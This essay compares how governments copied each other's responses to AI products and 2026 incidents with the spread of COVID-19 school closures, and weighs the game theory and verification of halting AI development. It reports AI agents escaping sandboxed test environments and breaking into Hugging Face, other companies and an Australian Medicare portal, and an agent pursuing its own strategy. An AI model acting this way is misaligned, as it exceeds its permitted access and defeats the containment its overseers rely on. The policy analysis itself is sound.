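Governments have several times restricted the same AI product within days of one another, but no response to AI has yet spread the way school closures did, to 157 countries. The clearest copying has happened more slowly, among American states whose laws share definitions and deadlines. In 2026, AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer without step-by-step instructions, broke into the systems of several companies and one government. Authorities in the United States, the European Union and Australia mostly responded to the incidents rather than to one another, and mostly used powers or plans they already had.

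### ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Grok

Governments reacted fastest to three chatbots: ChatGPT, made by the American company OpenAI; DeepSeek, a Chinese competitor; and Grok, which is built into the social network X.

| Product | First country to restrict public use | Other governments' moves |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 2023 | Italy, 31 March | Canada opens an investigation on 4 April and Spain on 13 April |
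| DeepSeek, 2025 | Italy, 30 January | Taiwan and Texas restrict official use on 31 January, Australia on 4 February, South Korean ministries from 5 February and New York State on 10 February |
| Grok, 2026 | Indonesia, 10 January | Malaysia blocks it on 11 January and the Philippines within the week; Britain opens an investigation on 12 January and California on 14 January |

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, issued the order against ChatGPT because it said OpenAI had no legal basis for training its models on personal data and did not check users' ages. OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable in Italy and brought it back on 28 April, after giving users more information and more control over their data. Like the first school closures, the order was fast, needed no new law and came before anyone could measure the harm. But no other EU country blocked ChatGPT. Regulators elsewhere opened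 inquiries, which were less disruptive than a ban and let them wait before deciding. Waiting was less risky than it had been with COVID-19 because any harm from ChatGPT was not doubling every few days, as infections had.

Canada's investigation began with a complaint, so it may not have been influenced by Italy's order. The order probably mattered more within the EU, where the national authorities all enforce the same data protection law. Once one of them had claimed that ChatGPT broke that law, the others had to consider whether they agreed. They set up a joint task force on 13 April, so from then on their responses were partly coordinated.

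The restrictions on DeepSeek look more like the lockdowns of March 2020. The company released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, and a week later its app was at the top of the download charts and American technology shares had fallen sharply. Every government got this news at once. Banning an app from official devices is also much easier than closing schools, because it disrupts almost nobody.

Governments could have reached the same decision on DeepSeek without looking at each other. Australia, Taiwan and Texas had all banned the Chinese-owned video app TikTok from official devices by 2023, and the same reasoning applied to another Chinese app, so they may have been following their own precedents. They didn't copy Italy's privacy regulator, the Garante, which blocked DeepSeek for the whole public on privacy grounds. The governments that acted in the following days restricted only official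 use and mostly cited security. South Korea came closest to the Italian approach when its privacy regulator suspended new downloads in mid-February.

The blocking of Grok is the best evidence of copying between neighbours. In early January 2026, X users were getting the chatbot to produce sexualised images of real women and, in some cases, of children. The first three countries to block it, Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines, all belong to the 11-member Association of Southeast Asian Nations. If the second and third countries had been drawn at random from the other 192 members of the United Nations, the chance that both belonged to the association would have been 10/192 × 9/191, or about 1 in 400.

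The cluster is unlikely to be a coincidence, but copying isn't the only explanation. Indonesia and Malaysia both have strict laws against pornography and long experience of blocking websites, so they would have been among the most likely to act anyway. Similar legal traditions also make it hard to tell whether Latin American neighbours copied each other's emergency declarations. Malaysia's regulator had already sent X two notices before Indonesia blocked Grok. Indonesia's example may have brought Malaysia's decision forward by a few days, much as Denmark's may have done for Norway.

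All three countries had restored access by early February, after X promised safeguards. This differs from 2020, when the tightening of restrictions spread between OECD neighbours but the loosening did not. However, X's promises gave all three the same reason to reopen, and three countries are too few to compare with 2020. The EU took longer and went further. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, a ban on AI systems that generate sexually explicit images of people without their consent applies from 2 December 2026.

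Nobody seems to have published a study of these restrictions comparable to the event-history studies of lockdowns. The three Grok blocks are too few to estimate the effect of even one variable. Adding the investigations in Britain and California would enlarge the sample, but it would treat a request for documents as the same decision as a nationwide block.

### State laws with the same definition

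Laws take longer to copy, but their wording can show what they were copied from. California's SB 53, adopted in September 2025, requires developers of the most capable AI models to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury (Fischer and Presta, *AI Goes Off Script*, 2026). New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which both take effect at the beginning of 2027, define such incidents in essentially the same way but set a deadline of 72 hours.

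Illinois shares its definition with California and its deadline with New York. A common shock can explain why three legislatures worried about AI in the same year, but it can't explain these matching details. They show that text spread between the states, but not how. Legislators may have read each other's bills, or companies and campaigners may have offered the same draft in all three capitals. Nobody has yet looked for matching details like these in the lockdown decrees of 2020.

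California's law, SB 53, has the earlier effective date, but New York's legislature passed the first version of its bill in June 2025, three months before California acted. Governor Kathy Hochul then had the bill changed to match SB 53 more closely, and said when she signed it in December that it built on California's framework. SB 53 had not yet taken effect, so New York could not have known how well it worked, which makes this imitation rather than learning by the definition used for lockdowns.

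The states may have had a good reason to copy the definition before anyone had tested it. A company that has to report to three states can do so more cheaply if they all define an incident the same way. Governments had no such reason to copy school closures. But states that copy the definition also copy its faults. Fischer and Presta call it narrow and write that none of the agents' escapes so far has clearly met it.

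Other parts of AI policy have spread over years. Britain and the United States announced institutes to test advanced AI in November 2023, Japan and Canada created theirs in 2024, and Australia announced one in November 2025. South Korea's parliament passed a broad AI law in December 2024, seven months after EU governments gave final approval to the AI Act. These policies have spread faster than hospital financing reform did, but slowly enough for officials to study each other's texts.

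### The agent incidents of 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents had escaped from a test environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. More cases followed, according to the Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, said on 30 July that its models had entered the systems of three organisations. Meta disclosed a similar case on 5 August, and Google confirmed on 18 September that its Gemini model had hacked three companies. On 24 September Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, revealed that an OpenAI agent had entered a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

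Governments thus faced the same series of shocks. The Straits Times' *Are we losing control of AI?* traces the alarm in September partly to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. His posts had more than 170 million views within a week. A government that acted in late September could have been responding to any of these shocks, or to what other governments had done since July.

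| Date in 2026 | Who acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 3 August | 15 US state attorneys general | Asked OpenAI to keep its records on the Hugging Face incident |
| 20 August | Alabama | Issued a subpoena to OpenAI |
| 29 August | European Commission | Sent its first requests for information under the AI Act |
| Early September | California | Announced an investigation |
| September | Australia | Ordered a rapid review of the Medicare breach |
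| 25 September | United States and China | Announced a channel for AI incidents |
| 29 September | White House and six companies | Signed a voluntary accord |
| 30 September | California | Issued a subpoena to OpenAI |
| 10 November | Australia | Announced a regulator and mandatory safeguards |
| 16 November | California | Sued OpenAI |

Observers disagree about how significant this is. *Бунт алгоритмів* (2026), from the Ukrainian outlet Інше ТВ, describes an avalanche of new AI laws, bills and lawsuits, with as many in September and October as in several earlier years combined. It attributes the rush to the incidents. But many of its examples have nothing to do with agents, such as a New York rule on chatbots that talk to children and Danish protection for people's faces and voices. Legislators also rarely draft such laws in a few weeks.

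Parekh (2026), in *AI: Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights*, described governments at the end of September as mostly "debating, drafting and waiting". Australia and California have done more since then, but his description still fits most of the lawmaking. By the end of November, Australia, the EU and the US federal government had no new binding rules in force in response to the incidents.

### American investigations

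The American states are the most likely place to find governments following each other in 2026, because several of them took similar steps against the same company. According to Dempsey's *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response*, the 15 attorneys general first wrote to OpenAI together, less than two weeks after it disclosed the attack. Alabama demanded documents 17 days later, and California opened its own investigation about two weeks after that. The joint letter shows coordination rather than one state following another.

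The short gaps between the states' actions are consistent with imitation, but the states also had the same public facts and similar consumer protection laws. A subpoena is a normal next step after a letter asking a company to keep its records. California had another reason to act because OpenAI has its headquarters there. When the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, issued his subpoena on 30 September, he was investigating multiple "incidents". Google's disclosure and the news from Australia had come in the previous two weeks, and they explain his timing at least as well as Alabama's subpoena six weeks earlier.

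California's lawsuit seems to rest on its own investigators' findings. According to Pravda.ru's *California sues OpenAI over alleged loss of control*, the state alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, more often than the public knew. OpenAI calls the problem industry-wide. If the account is right, California did much more than follow other governments, because it acted on information they lacked.

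The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law nationally, is also investigating AI companies. Axios reported in September that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, so neither the disclosure nor the states can have prompted it.

### The European Union's questions

The European Commission sent its requests soon after the incidents, but also soon after it gained the power to send them. Its AI Office's enforcement powers over developers of general-purpose models began on 2 August. The office sent its first formal requests on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set concerned safety and security. The other went to companies that had not published summaries of their training data, an issue unrelated to break-ins by AI agents.

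Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said the safety requests went to about ten companies with the most advanced models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese firms, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. So the requests did not single out the companies with known incidents either. The Commission would probably have questioned most of the recipients in its first months of enforcement whatever happened in July.

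The incidents did affect what the Commission asked. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that the questions cover whether models run in environments they can't break out of. She also cites an unconfirmed Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily and that the AI Office found them insufficient. On 9 October the Commission convened its scientific panel for a special meeting on loss of control (European Commission, *AI Scientific Panel*). Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* says the requests followed the panel's advice, but the first requests had been sent almost six weeks before that meeting.

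It is unclear whether the AI Act applies. The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico argues that the exemption ends once a model leaves its test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Lawyers dispute this. By October, the Commission had only asked for information. It had established no violation and imposed no penalty, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*.

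None of this suggests that Brussels was following the American states, though Alabama issued its subpoena nine days before Brussels sent its requests. The law had set the starting date long before, and Brussels based its questions on the incidents.

### Australia's own breach

Australia responded to an incident on its own government's systems. An AI agent entered the Medicare portal on 18 June while looking for figures on medicine spending. According to Stone (2026), in *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup*, OpenAI says it discovered this 54 days later, and it took another 30 days to tell the government. It emailed a general public inbox. The portal held only aggregate statistics, and Prime Minister Albanese called the direct consequences minor and complained mainly about the delay.

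On 10 November he announced a regulator for the most advanced AI. Companies will have to allow independent evaluation of their models, keep security controls at every stage of development, and notify the government rapidly of incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of its rapid review. One suggests a criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from doing harm, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

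Albanese had already promised legally binding AI standards in his government's *AI in Australia's interests* (2026), published six days before OpenAI announced the Hugging Face attack. SBS described the July plan as a shift away from Australia's light-touch approach, but in its account the plan dealt mainly with data centres, education, workplaces and productivity. The breach most likely explains why the government added a safety regulator to its plans, but not its earlier decision to legislate.

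Support from the companies also helped. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian parliament that they supported mandatory reporting of agent incidents, according to the Romanian article *Inteligența artificială a accesat fără autorizație un sistem guvernamental*. If companies tell every government the same thing, many countries could soon have similar reporting rules without copying each other.

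Unlike the Norwegian opposition, which cited Denmark as a model in 2020, Albanese has not cited other governments and presents Australia as ahead of them. In July he said Australia would be the first country to bring these issues into a single national framework, according to Computer Weekly, and in November he called it a first mover. A leader who wants credit for being first has reason not to mention foreign examples, so his silence about them is weak evidence that Australia didn't copy them.

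The measures overlap at least partly. The EU already required developers to report serious incidents, and the AI Office's requests also cover two of Australia's three requirements, security and outside evaluation. Australian officials may have borrowed from European law, or the incidents may have exposed the same gaps to everyone. The full review might show which explanation is right, but the government has not released it.

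Australia has not yet adopted these rules. The review recommends that officials consider mandatory reporting, but according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026), it creates no duty and sets no starting date.

Four days after Albanese revealed the Medicare breach, the research group Transluce told the Canadian government that agents had tried to hack the website of Canada's national library and archives in May and June. The attempts apparently failed, and Transluce could not firmly attribute them to OpenAI. The government said it had seen no sign of a compromise and was conducting a review. Australia and Canada have close ties and similar institutions, and both governments learned in September that agents had targeted their websites. Australia, which had suffered a breach, promised a regulator, while Canada did little. We would expect this difference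 if governments were reacting more to their own losses than to each other.

### Agreements in place of copying

The US federal government chose an agreement with AI companies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September and committed to four layers of controls and audits. The accord is voluntary, so it doesn't replace the reporting duties in California's law or the AI Act. No other government had done anything like it that summer. It came 17 days after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly argued for slowing AI development, and domestic pressure of this kind explains the accord better than any foreign example.

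EU governments also adopted a joint "Dublin Declaration" in favour of trustworthy and safe AI at a conference on 14 October, according to Kleine Zeitung's *KI-Wettlauf auf Kosten der Sicherheit?*. The declaration's stated aims include European sovereignty in AI and public knowledge of AI, so it was only partly a response to the incidents.

The channel between the United States and China comes closest to the kind of coordination that was missing in early 2020. The two governments announced it on 25 September, during President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington. It doesn't commit either government to any restrictions. But if they use it to share what they know about an incident, each will have less need to infer the danger from the other's actions.

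## Would an AI warning sign set off a similar chain of government action?

An AI warning sign could lead several governments to ban the same product within days, but it probably wouldn't set off a chain of halts to AI development. Closing schools in March 2020 protected a country's residents even if no other country followed, whereas a country that stops developing advanced AI gives up the benefits of that work and is still exposed to whatever its rivals build. Governments could close schools by copying each other, but a lasting halt would take an agreement between the United States and China and some way for each to check that the other had stopped.

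### Five conditions that helped closures spread

Evidence from 2020 suggests that five conditions helped closures spread. Nobody has measured how much each one contributed. They probably depended on each other, since WHO's January 2020 emergency declaration had little effect on closures while the danger still seemed far away.

| Condition | Spring 2020 | AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A danger counted daily in public | Cases and deaths in each country | No comparable count |
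| A simple measure ready to use | Closing schools by decree | Blocking a product, but not halting development |
| A visible first mover among peers | Italy, then Denmark | Only for product bans |
| A benefit to the country that acts alone | Fewer infections at home | Likely for a product ban, doubtful for a halt |
| A trusted body to declare the emergency | WHO | None |

Public databases collect AI incidents, and *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) proposes sorting types of incident into six phases, as epidemiologists do with infectious diseases. But a count of incidents would be less informative to governments than a count of infections. A hundred infections today lead to more next week because each patient can infect others, whereas a hundred break-ins by AI agents don't show how likely a much worse event is. The essayist Gwern made a related point about Microsoft's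 erratic Bing chatbot in 2023, writing that a warning shot "is a conclusion, not a fact or observation" and that other people may see the same event as a minor bug (quoted in a comment on *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*).

Governments do have a simple measure for AI products, which is to ban them. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) describes how the US government banned worldwide access to Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced hacking abilities, in June 2026. It also barred the public release of OpenAI's latest model. Less than two weeks earlier it had opted for a voluntary review process, and by the end of the month it had lifted both restrictions. Such a ban doesn't cover models that a company uses only internally, which Leicht and Phillips-Robins think could pose some of the most serious risks.

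No country has halted AI development, so governments have no example to copy. In September 2026 the British MP Alex Sobel presented a bill to ban artificial superintelligence, soon after two members of the US Congress proposed something similar, according to Common Dreams' *Don't Wait, Regulate*. This may be imitation among legislators, but a bill puts less pressure on other governments than Italy's lockdown did.

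AI also has no equivalent of the WHO. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), a report from the London think tank Chatham House on how a crisis could lead to global rules, finds no international institution that looks well suited to managing a global AI crisis. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance* raises the question of who would decide that an incident had become an international emergency. Without such a body, governments would have to judge the danger from company statements, their own experts and each other's reactions. This could make them slower to act, or more inclined to copy whoever acts first.

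### What copying can achieve

Suppose closing schools does a country 3 units of harm and prevents 4 units of harm from illness. The country is better off by 1 unit whatever its neighbours do, so a government that knew these numbers would not need an example from abroad to decide to close schools.

Copying matters when a government doesn't know the benefits and harms of closing and takes a neighbour's closure as evidence that the benefit is large. If closing does 3 units of harm, each country that copies gains 1 when the true benefit is 4 but loses 2 when it is only 1.

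Suppose two rival countries are developing advanced AI. When one halts, it loses 3, but each country gains 2 because the halt reduces a danger they share. The table shows what one country gains or loses.

| | The rival halts | The rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| The country halts | 2 + 2 − 3 = 1 | 2 − 3 = −1 |
| The country continues | 2 | 0 |

Both countries are better off if both halt than if neither does, but each is 1 better off by continuing, whatever the other does. If one halts, it loses 1 and its rival gains 2, so the rival has no reason to follow. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Halting is worthwhile only as part of a deal in which each country stops because the other does.

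Each country's threat to copy the other can keep such a deal in place. Suppose the two countries decide every month whether to continue, each will resume for good if it catches the other cheating, and each values a gain next month at 90% of the same gain now. If keeping the deal gains a country 1 a month, its total value is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, which adds up to 10. A country that secretly continues gains 2 a month until it is caught, and nothing after that. Six months of cheating are worth about 9.4 and seven months about 10.4, so the deal holds only if each country can catch the other within six months. Even six months would be too long if a few months of secret work gave the cheater a lasting lead.

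This example assumes that a lone halt does some good. People who fear that AI could escape human control often think the danger is the same whoever builds it. In that case, a halt might bring each country 4 if both stop and nothing if only one does. Both would still gain 1 from a joint halt, but a country that continued while its rival stopped would now get 0 instead of 2, so it would do better to follow. Copying could then produce a joint halt, but the first country to stop would be 3 worse off until the other followed. Whether one country's halt would be enough to persuade another therefore depends partly on what leaders believe about the danger. If they think the winner of the race could control the technology, they have little reason to follow a rival that stops.

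### Why two countries matter more than many neighbours

Adoption density, the main measure in the OECD study of lockdowns, gives every country in a region equal weight. That is reasonable for school closures but would be misleading for a halt to AI development. According to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), the United States has roughly 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the European Union about 5%. If every country except the United States and China halted, about 90% of that capacity would still be running.

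America's larger share of computing capacity doesn't mean it could remove most of the danger by itself, because a developer needs only enough capacity to build one dangerous system. Other countries could still affect the outcome by closing their markets to a product or by helping the two powers reach an agreement. But a government would learn very little about its own safety by counting how many countries had announced a halt.

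In November 2024, the United States and China agreed that humans, not AI, should make decisions about using nuclear weapons. Neither had much to gain from letting AI make those decisions, so the agreement is weak evidence that they would accept a restriction that required them to give up a significant advantage.

### COVID-19 as a precedent

Writers on AI risk often use "warning shot" to mean an event that alerts people to a much greater danger. In 2020, AI safety researchers debated what the pandemic implied about how governments would respond to one. Pessimists pointed out that Western countries had at least a month's warning from China, yet most didn't stock up on protective equipment or expand testing. Others replied that most institutions had acted within about two months, which was too slow for a virus but might be fast enough if dangerous AI took years to develop.

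Soares (2022), in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much*, argues that governments would not act sensibly. His main example is gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more dangerous to study them. Governments didn't agree to ban it even after a pandemic that killed tens of millions, although few people have a financial interest in it. He argues that they are even less likely to agree on AI, which has enormous economic forces behind it.

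Commenters on the post suggest counterexamples, including the slow spread of nuclear weapons and the ban on chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. One recalls that the researcher Anders Sandberg concluded that things are easy to ban "as long as nobody really wants to have them". Nuclear weapons don't fit that rule, but another commenter notes that the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to stop other countries from getting them and had the power to pressure smaller states. This supports the idea that two leading powers matter more than the number of countries that agree, but it gives less reason to hope that those powers would restrain themselves. In another discussion of the post, a critic objects that COVID-19 doesn't prove governments are hopeless, since they have responded strongly to other threats.

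The studies of lockdowns concern emergency response, while Soares's argument concerns prevention. In March 2020 governments responded to an emergency that was already under way, and most did so within two weeks. A ban on dangerous research would have been an attempt to prevent the next one. Chatham House likewise treats the pandemic as a failure that AI governance must avoid, because it left almost no lasting international arrangements for similar threats. Governments can impose emergency restrictions quickly and still do little about prevention. For AI, this suggests that a visible disaster would lead to fast action, while a test result pointing to a future disaster might not.

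Others expect governments to move suddenly. *You, yes you, need a February 2020 checklist for AI policy*, a memo written in early 2026, predicts that AI will abruptly become the most important political issue. It argues that officials have no time to think in a crisis, so they carry out plans that already exist. After the 11 September 2001 attacks, the US government adopted earlier proposals for intelligence reform, but also went to war with Iraq. In 2020, by contrast, most countries' pandemic plans did not include lockdowns. Governments took the idea from China and Italy, so they can also adopt an untested measure from abroad.

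*Warning shots*, a post on the newsletter The Real AI, suggests that leaders might act without waiting for a disaster. An AI that escaped control could kill them along with everyone else, so they should take the risk as seriously as a possible war. The post compares this with nuclear weapons, whose power governments understood before anyone had set one off. But that understanding led the United States to build the bomb, partly for fear that Germany would do so first. Leaders who take AI seriously could likewise decide to develop it faster.

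The brief ban on Mythos is better evidence that a government can change course quickly. The ban followed warnings from companies that had tested the model and believed it could endanger critical infrastructure. But the threat was familiar, and the government could address it by restricting access to the model, without having to stop anyone from developing better ones.

### Where the comparison fails

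Governments in 2020 disagreed about how to respond to the virus, but few would have denied that they faced an infectious disease. According to an article in Lawfare, policymakers' views of AI differ far more. Even if governments watch each other closely, one may see a break-in by an AI agent as a security flaw while another sees it as a step towards losing control.

Governments might also disagree about what caused a disaster. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* points out that a pandemic started with the help of AI might never be traced back to it, just as the origin of COVID-19 is still disputed. That dispute didn't prevent lockdowns in 2020, because closing schools made sense wherever the virus came from. But a government that didn't think AI was responsible for a disaster would see little reason to restrict it.

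An AI emergency could also leave governments no time to imitate one another. According to *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), some incidents could unfold faster than people can make decisions. Even in March 2020, governments needed days to follow one another. Each could also close its own schools without asking anyone, whereas containing an AI system that had spread across borders might require other countries' cooperation, or action on their territory without permission.

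Governments imposed costly lockdowns to fight a virus that no country wanted. AI differs because it has customers and investors, companies and governments want it to become more capable, and many of them believe that falling behind would be dangerous. The speed of school closures is therefore weak evidence of how quickly countries would give up a technology they value.

### Copying the wrong response

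If a warning sign made AI look powerful as well as dangerous, governments might copy each other's investments rather than their restrictions. The Soviet satellite Sputnik had this effect in 1957. According to an essay on warning shots and "epistemological collapse", it set off the space race, and the budget of the US National Science Foundation had tripled by 1959. In the two-country example, continuing is always the better choice for each country acting alone, so countries are more likely to imitate each other by racing.

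Restrictions could also be badly designed. Leicht and Phillips-Robins fear that if civilian agencies lack the expertise to respond, intelligence agencies and the military will take over, with a preference for secrecy and central control. They give the example of a sudden ban on open-source models (which anyone can download and modify) based on secret tests that companies and researchers couldn't challenge. Another government that saw only the ban couldn't judge whether the tests justified it. If it copied the ban, later governments could mistake the two bans for two independent findings of danger.

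During the pandemic, OECD governments followed their neighbours in tightening rules but apparently not in loosening them, which suggests that AI restrictions could outlast the reasons for them. The few AI cases so far look different. The US government lifted its ban on Mythos within weeks, and the three Southeast Asian countries that blocked Grok soon restored access. But in both cases, companies had a strong interest in getting the restriction lifted. A ban on research that had not yet produced a product might have fewer opponents.

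Failing to act can be just as hard to reverse. Once a developer releases an open-source model, no government can recall every copy, and exported chips are equally hard to get back. A government unsure about a new model could delay its release for a fixed period and publish the reasons. If the delay proved unnecessary, other countries would at least know what evidence had led to it.

### The case against slowing down

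One of the two main arguments against slowing AI development is that the danger is speculative. Leicht and Phillips-Robins report that the investor Marc Andreessen and David Sacks, who used to oversee AI policy at the White House, dismiss most such risks as hypothetical, although Sacks conceded that the cyber risks of Mythos were more real. Comparisons with the pandemic have met similar criticism. In February 2026 the AI executive Matt Shumer likened the moment to February 2020 in an essay that drew 85 million views, according to Fortune (2026). Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI*, agree that AI can now do complex work very quickly, but call the essay's tone and most of its conclusions irresponsible.

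In the two-country example, these critics would say that the assumed benefit of a halt is too high. If each halt brought both countries only 1 instead of 2, a joint halt would leave each country with 1 + 1 − 3 = −1, and an agreement would be a mistake even if both countries kept to it. The same is true if the benefit is 2 but the cost is more than 4, for example because a halt would delay important medical advances.

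The other argument is that rivals would not stop. Business Today's *OpenAI may hit the brakes on AI development, Sam Altman tells staff* notes that a company that slows down could lose customers and influence, and that Western companies worry about Chinese competitors outside any agreement. An expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks slowing the race could be harder than negotiating the Cold War's nuclear arms treaties. This is a good argument against halting alone, but not against an agreement that each country can check. Better verification would not persuade people who think the danger is too small to justify a halt.

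### Agreeing on triggers in advance

Several proposals would give governments a better guide than each other's decisions. The simplest is to decide beforehand what counts as an emergency. *Skynet Isn't Sci-Fi*, a commentary from the GW Regulatory Studies Center, attributes part of the delay in early 2020 to a failure to recognise that the outbreak had already crossed a threshold. Under an if-then commitment, a particular finding, such as evidence that an AI model can help make a biological weapon, would automatically trigger a particular response.

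Chatham House recommends agreeing on such "red lines" and drafting treaties before a crisis, so that diplomats have a text to adapt. Its example is the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which limits a group of gases used in refrigeration. The United States had a full draft years before other countries were willing to agree. This makes sense for AI too, although a draft saves time only once the main powers want an agreement.

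Disputes about triggers can also become a reason to do nothing. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) warns that governments may disagree about where a threshold lies or whether a model has crossed it. It suggests preparing capabilities that would be useful in many different crises. In a small pilot, joint international action ranked near the top under most of the decision rules used. The researchers don't put much weight on the ranking because they had rated only 13 of 65 government capabilities, each at most twice.

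*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré et al., 2026) tested a set of triggers on ten AI incidents. It found that the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 mostly require companies to report only after harm has occurred. Under SB 53, for instance, a company must report the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. The WHO's rules are stricter, requiring countries to report even a single case of smallpox.

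The researchers' own triggers follow WHO's example by requiring immediate international action if a developer loses control of a model, even if nobody has been hurt. Of the ten incidents, five met the triggers for an international response, two for an alert and three for neither. The incident in which an autonomous agent pursued its own strategy warranted only an alert. Governments might therefore agree on the triggers and still disagree about whether an incident like those of 2026 met them. The researchers also chose the incidents, so the test doesn't show how well the triggers would work on cases they hadn't considered.

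### Sharing evidence and checking compliance

Governments that imitate each other see each other's decisions but not the evidence behind them. Joint testing would address this weakness. Chatham House proposes giving the international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, a formal role in crises. If several institutes tested the same model and published their results, a government could tell whether another's decision reflected a new warning or was copied. The institutes would need common standards first. The Korea Times reports that nine of the twelve leading AI companies have set thresholds for extra caution, but there is no common benchmark.

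Fast reporting would help for the same reason. The EU's code of practice gives companies two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a deadline of 24 hours from discovery. These deadlines don't help if the company doesn't notice the incident. OpenAI took weeks to discover that its agent had entered Australia's Medicare portal, so a 24-hour rule would have shortened only the delay after discovery.

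Shared tests and reports could convince both rivals that a halt is worthwhile, but each would still gain by continuing in secret. A halt therefore depends most on verification. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, wants a law requiring developers to post information about their training runs in a public database, so that outsiders could follow them in real time. Outsiders could then see if a company that reported honestly did something alarming. To detect a secret government project left out of the database, inspectors would also need to be able to find unreported data centres or measure how much computing power a known one was using. Companies might resist the law because the database could help competitors copy their methods.

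An international inspectorate could do this work. In February 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the world urgently needed something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Just Security supports the idea but warns governments against waiting as long as they did for that agency, which took about a decade to set up. The warning seems justified, since the Pandemic Agreement is still not open for signature more than a year after WHO's members adopted it.

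The United States and China could start sooner by themselves, using the channel for AI incidents that they announced in September 2026. They could exchange test results through it and agree on what would justify a joint halt. But neither could safely stop until both had let inspectors into some of their most valuable and secret facilities.
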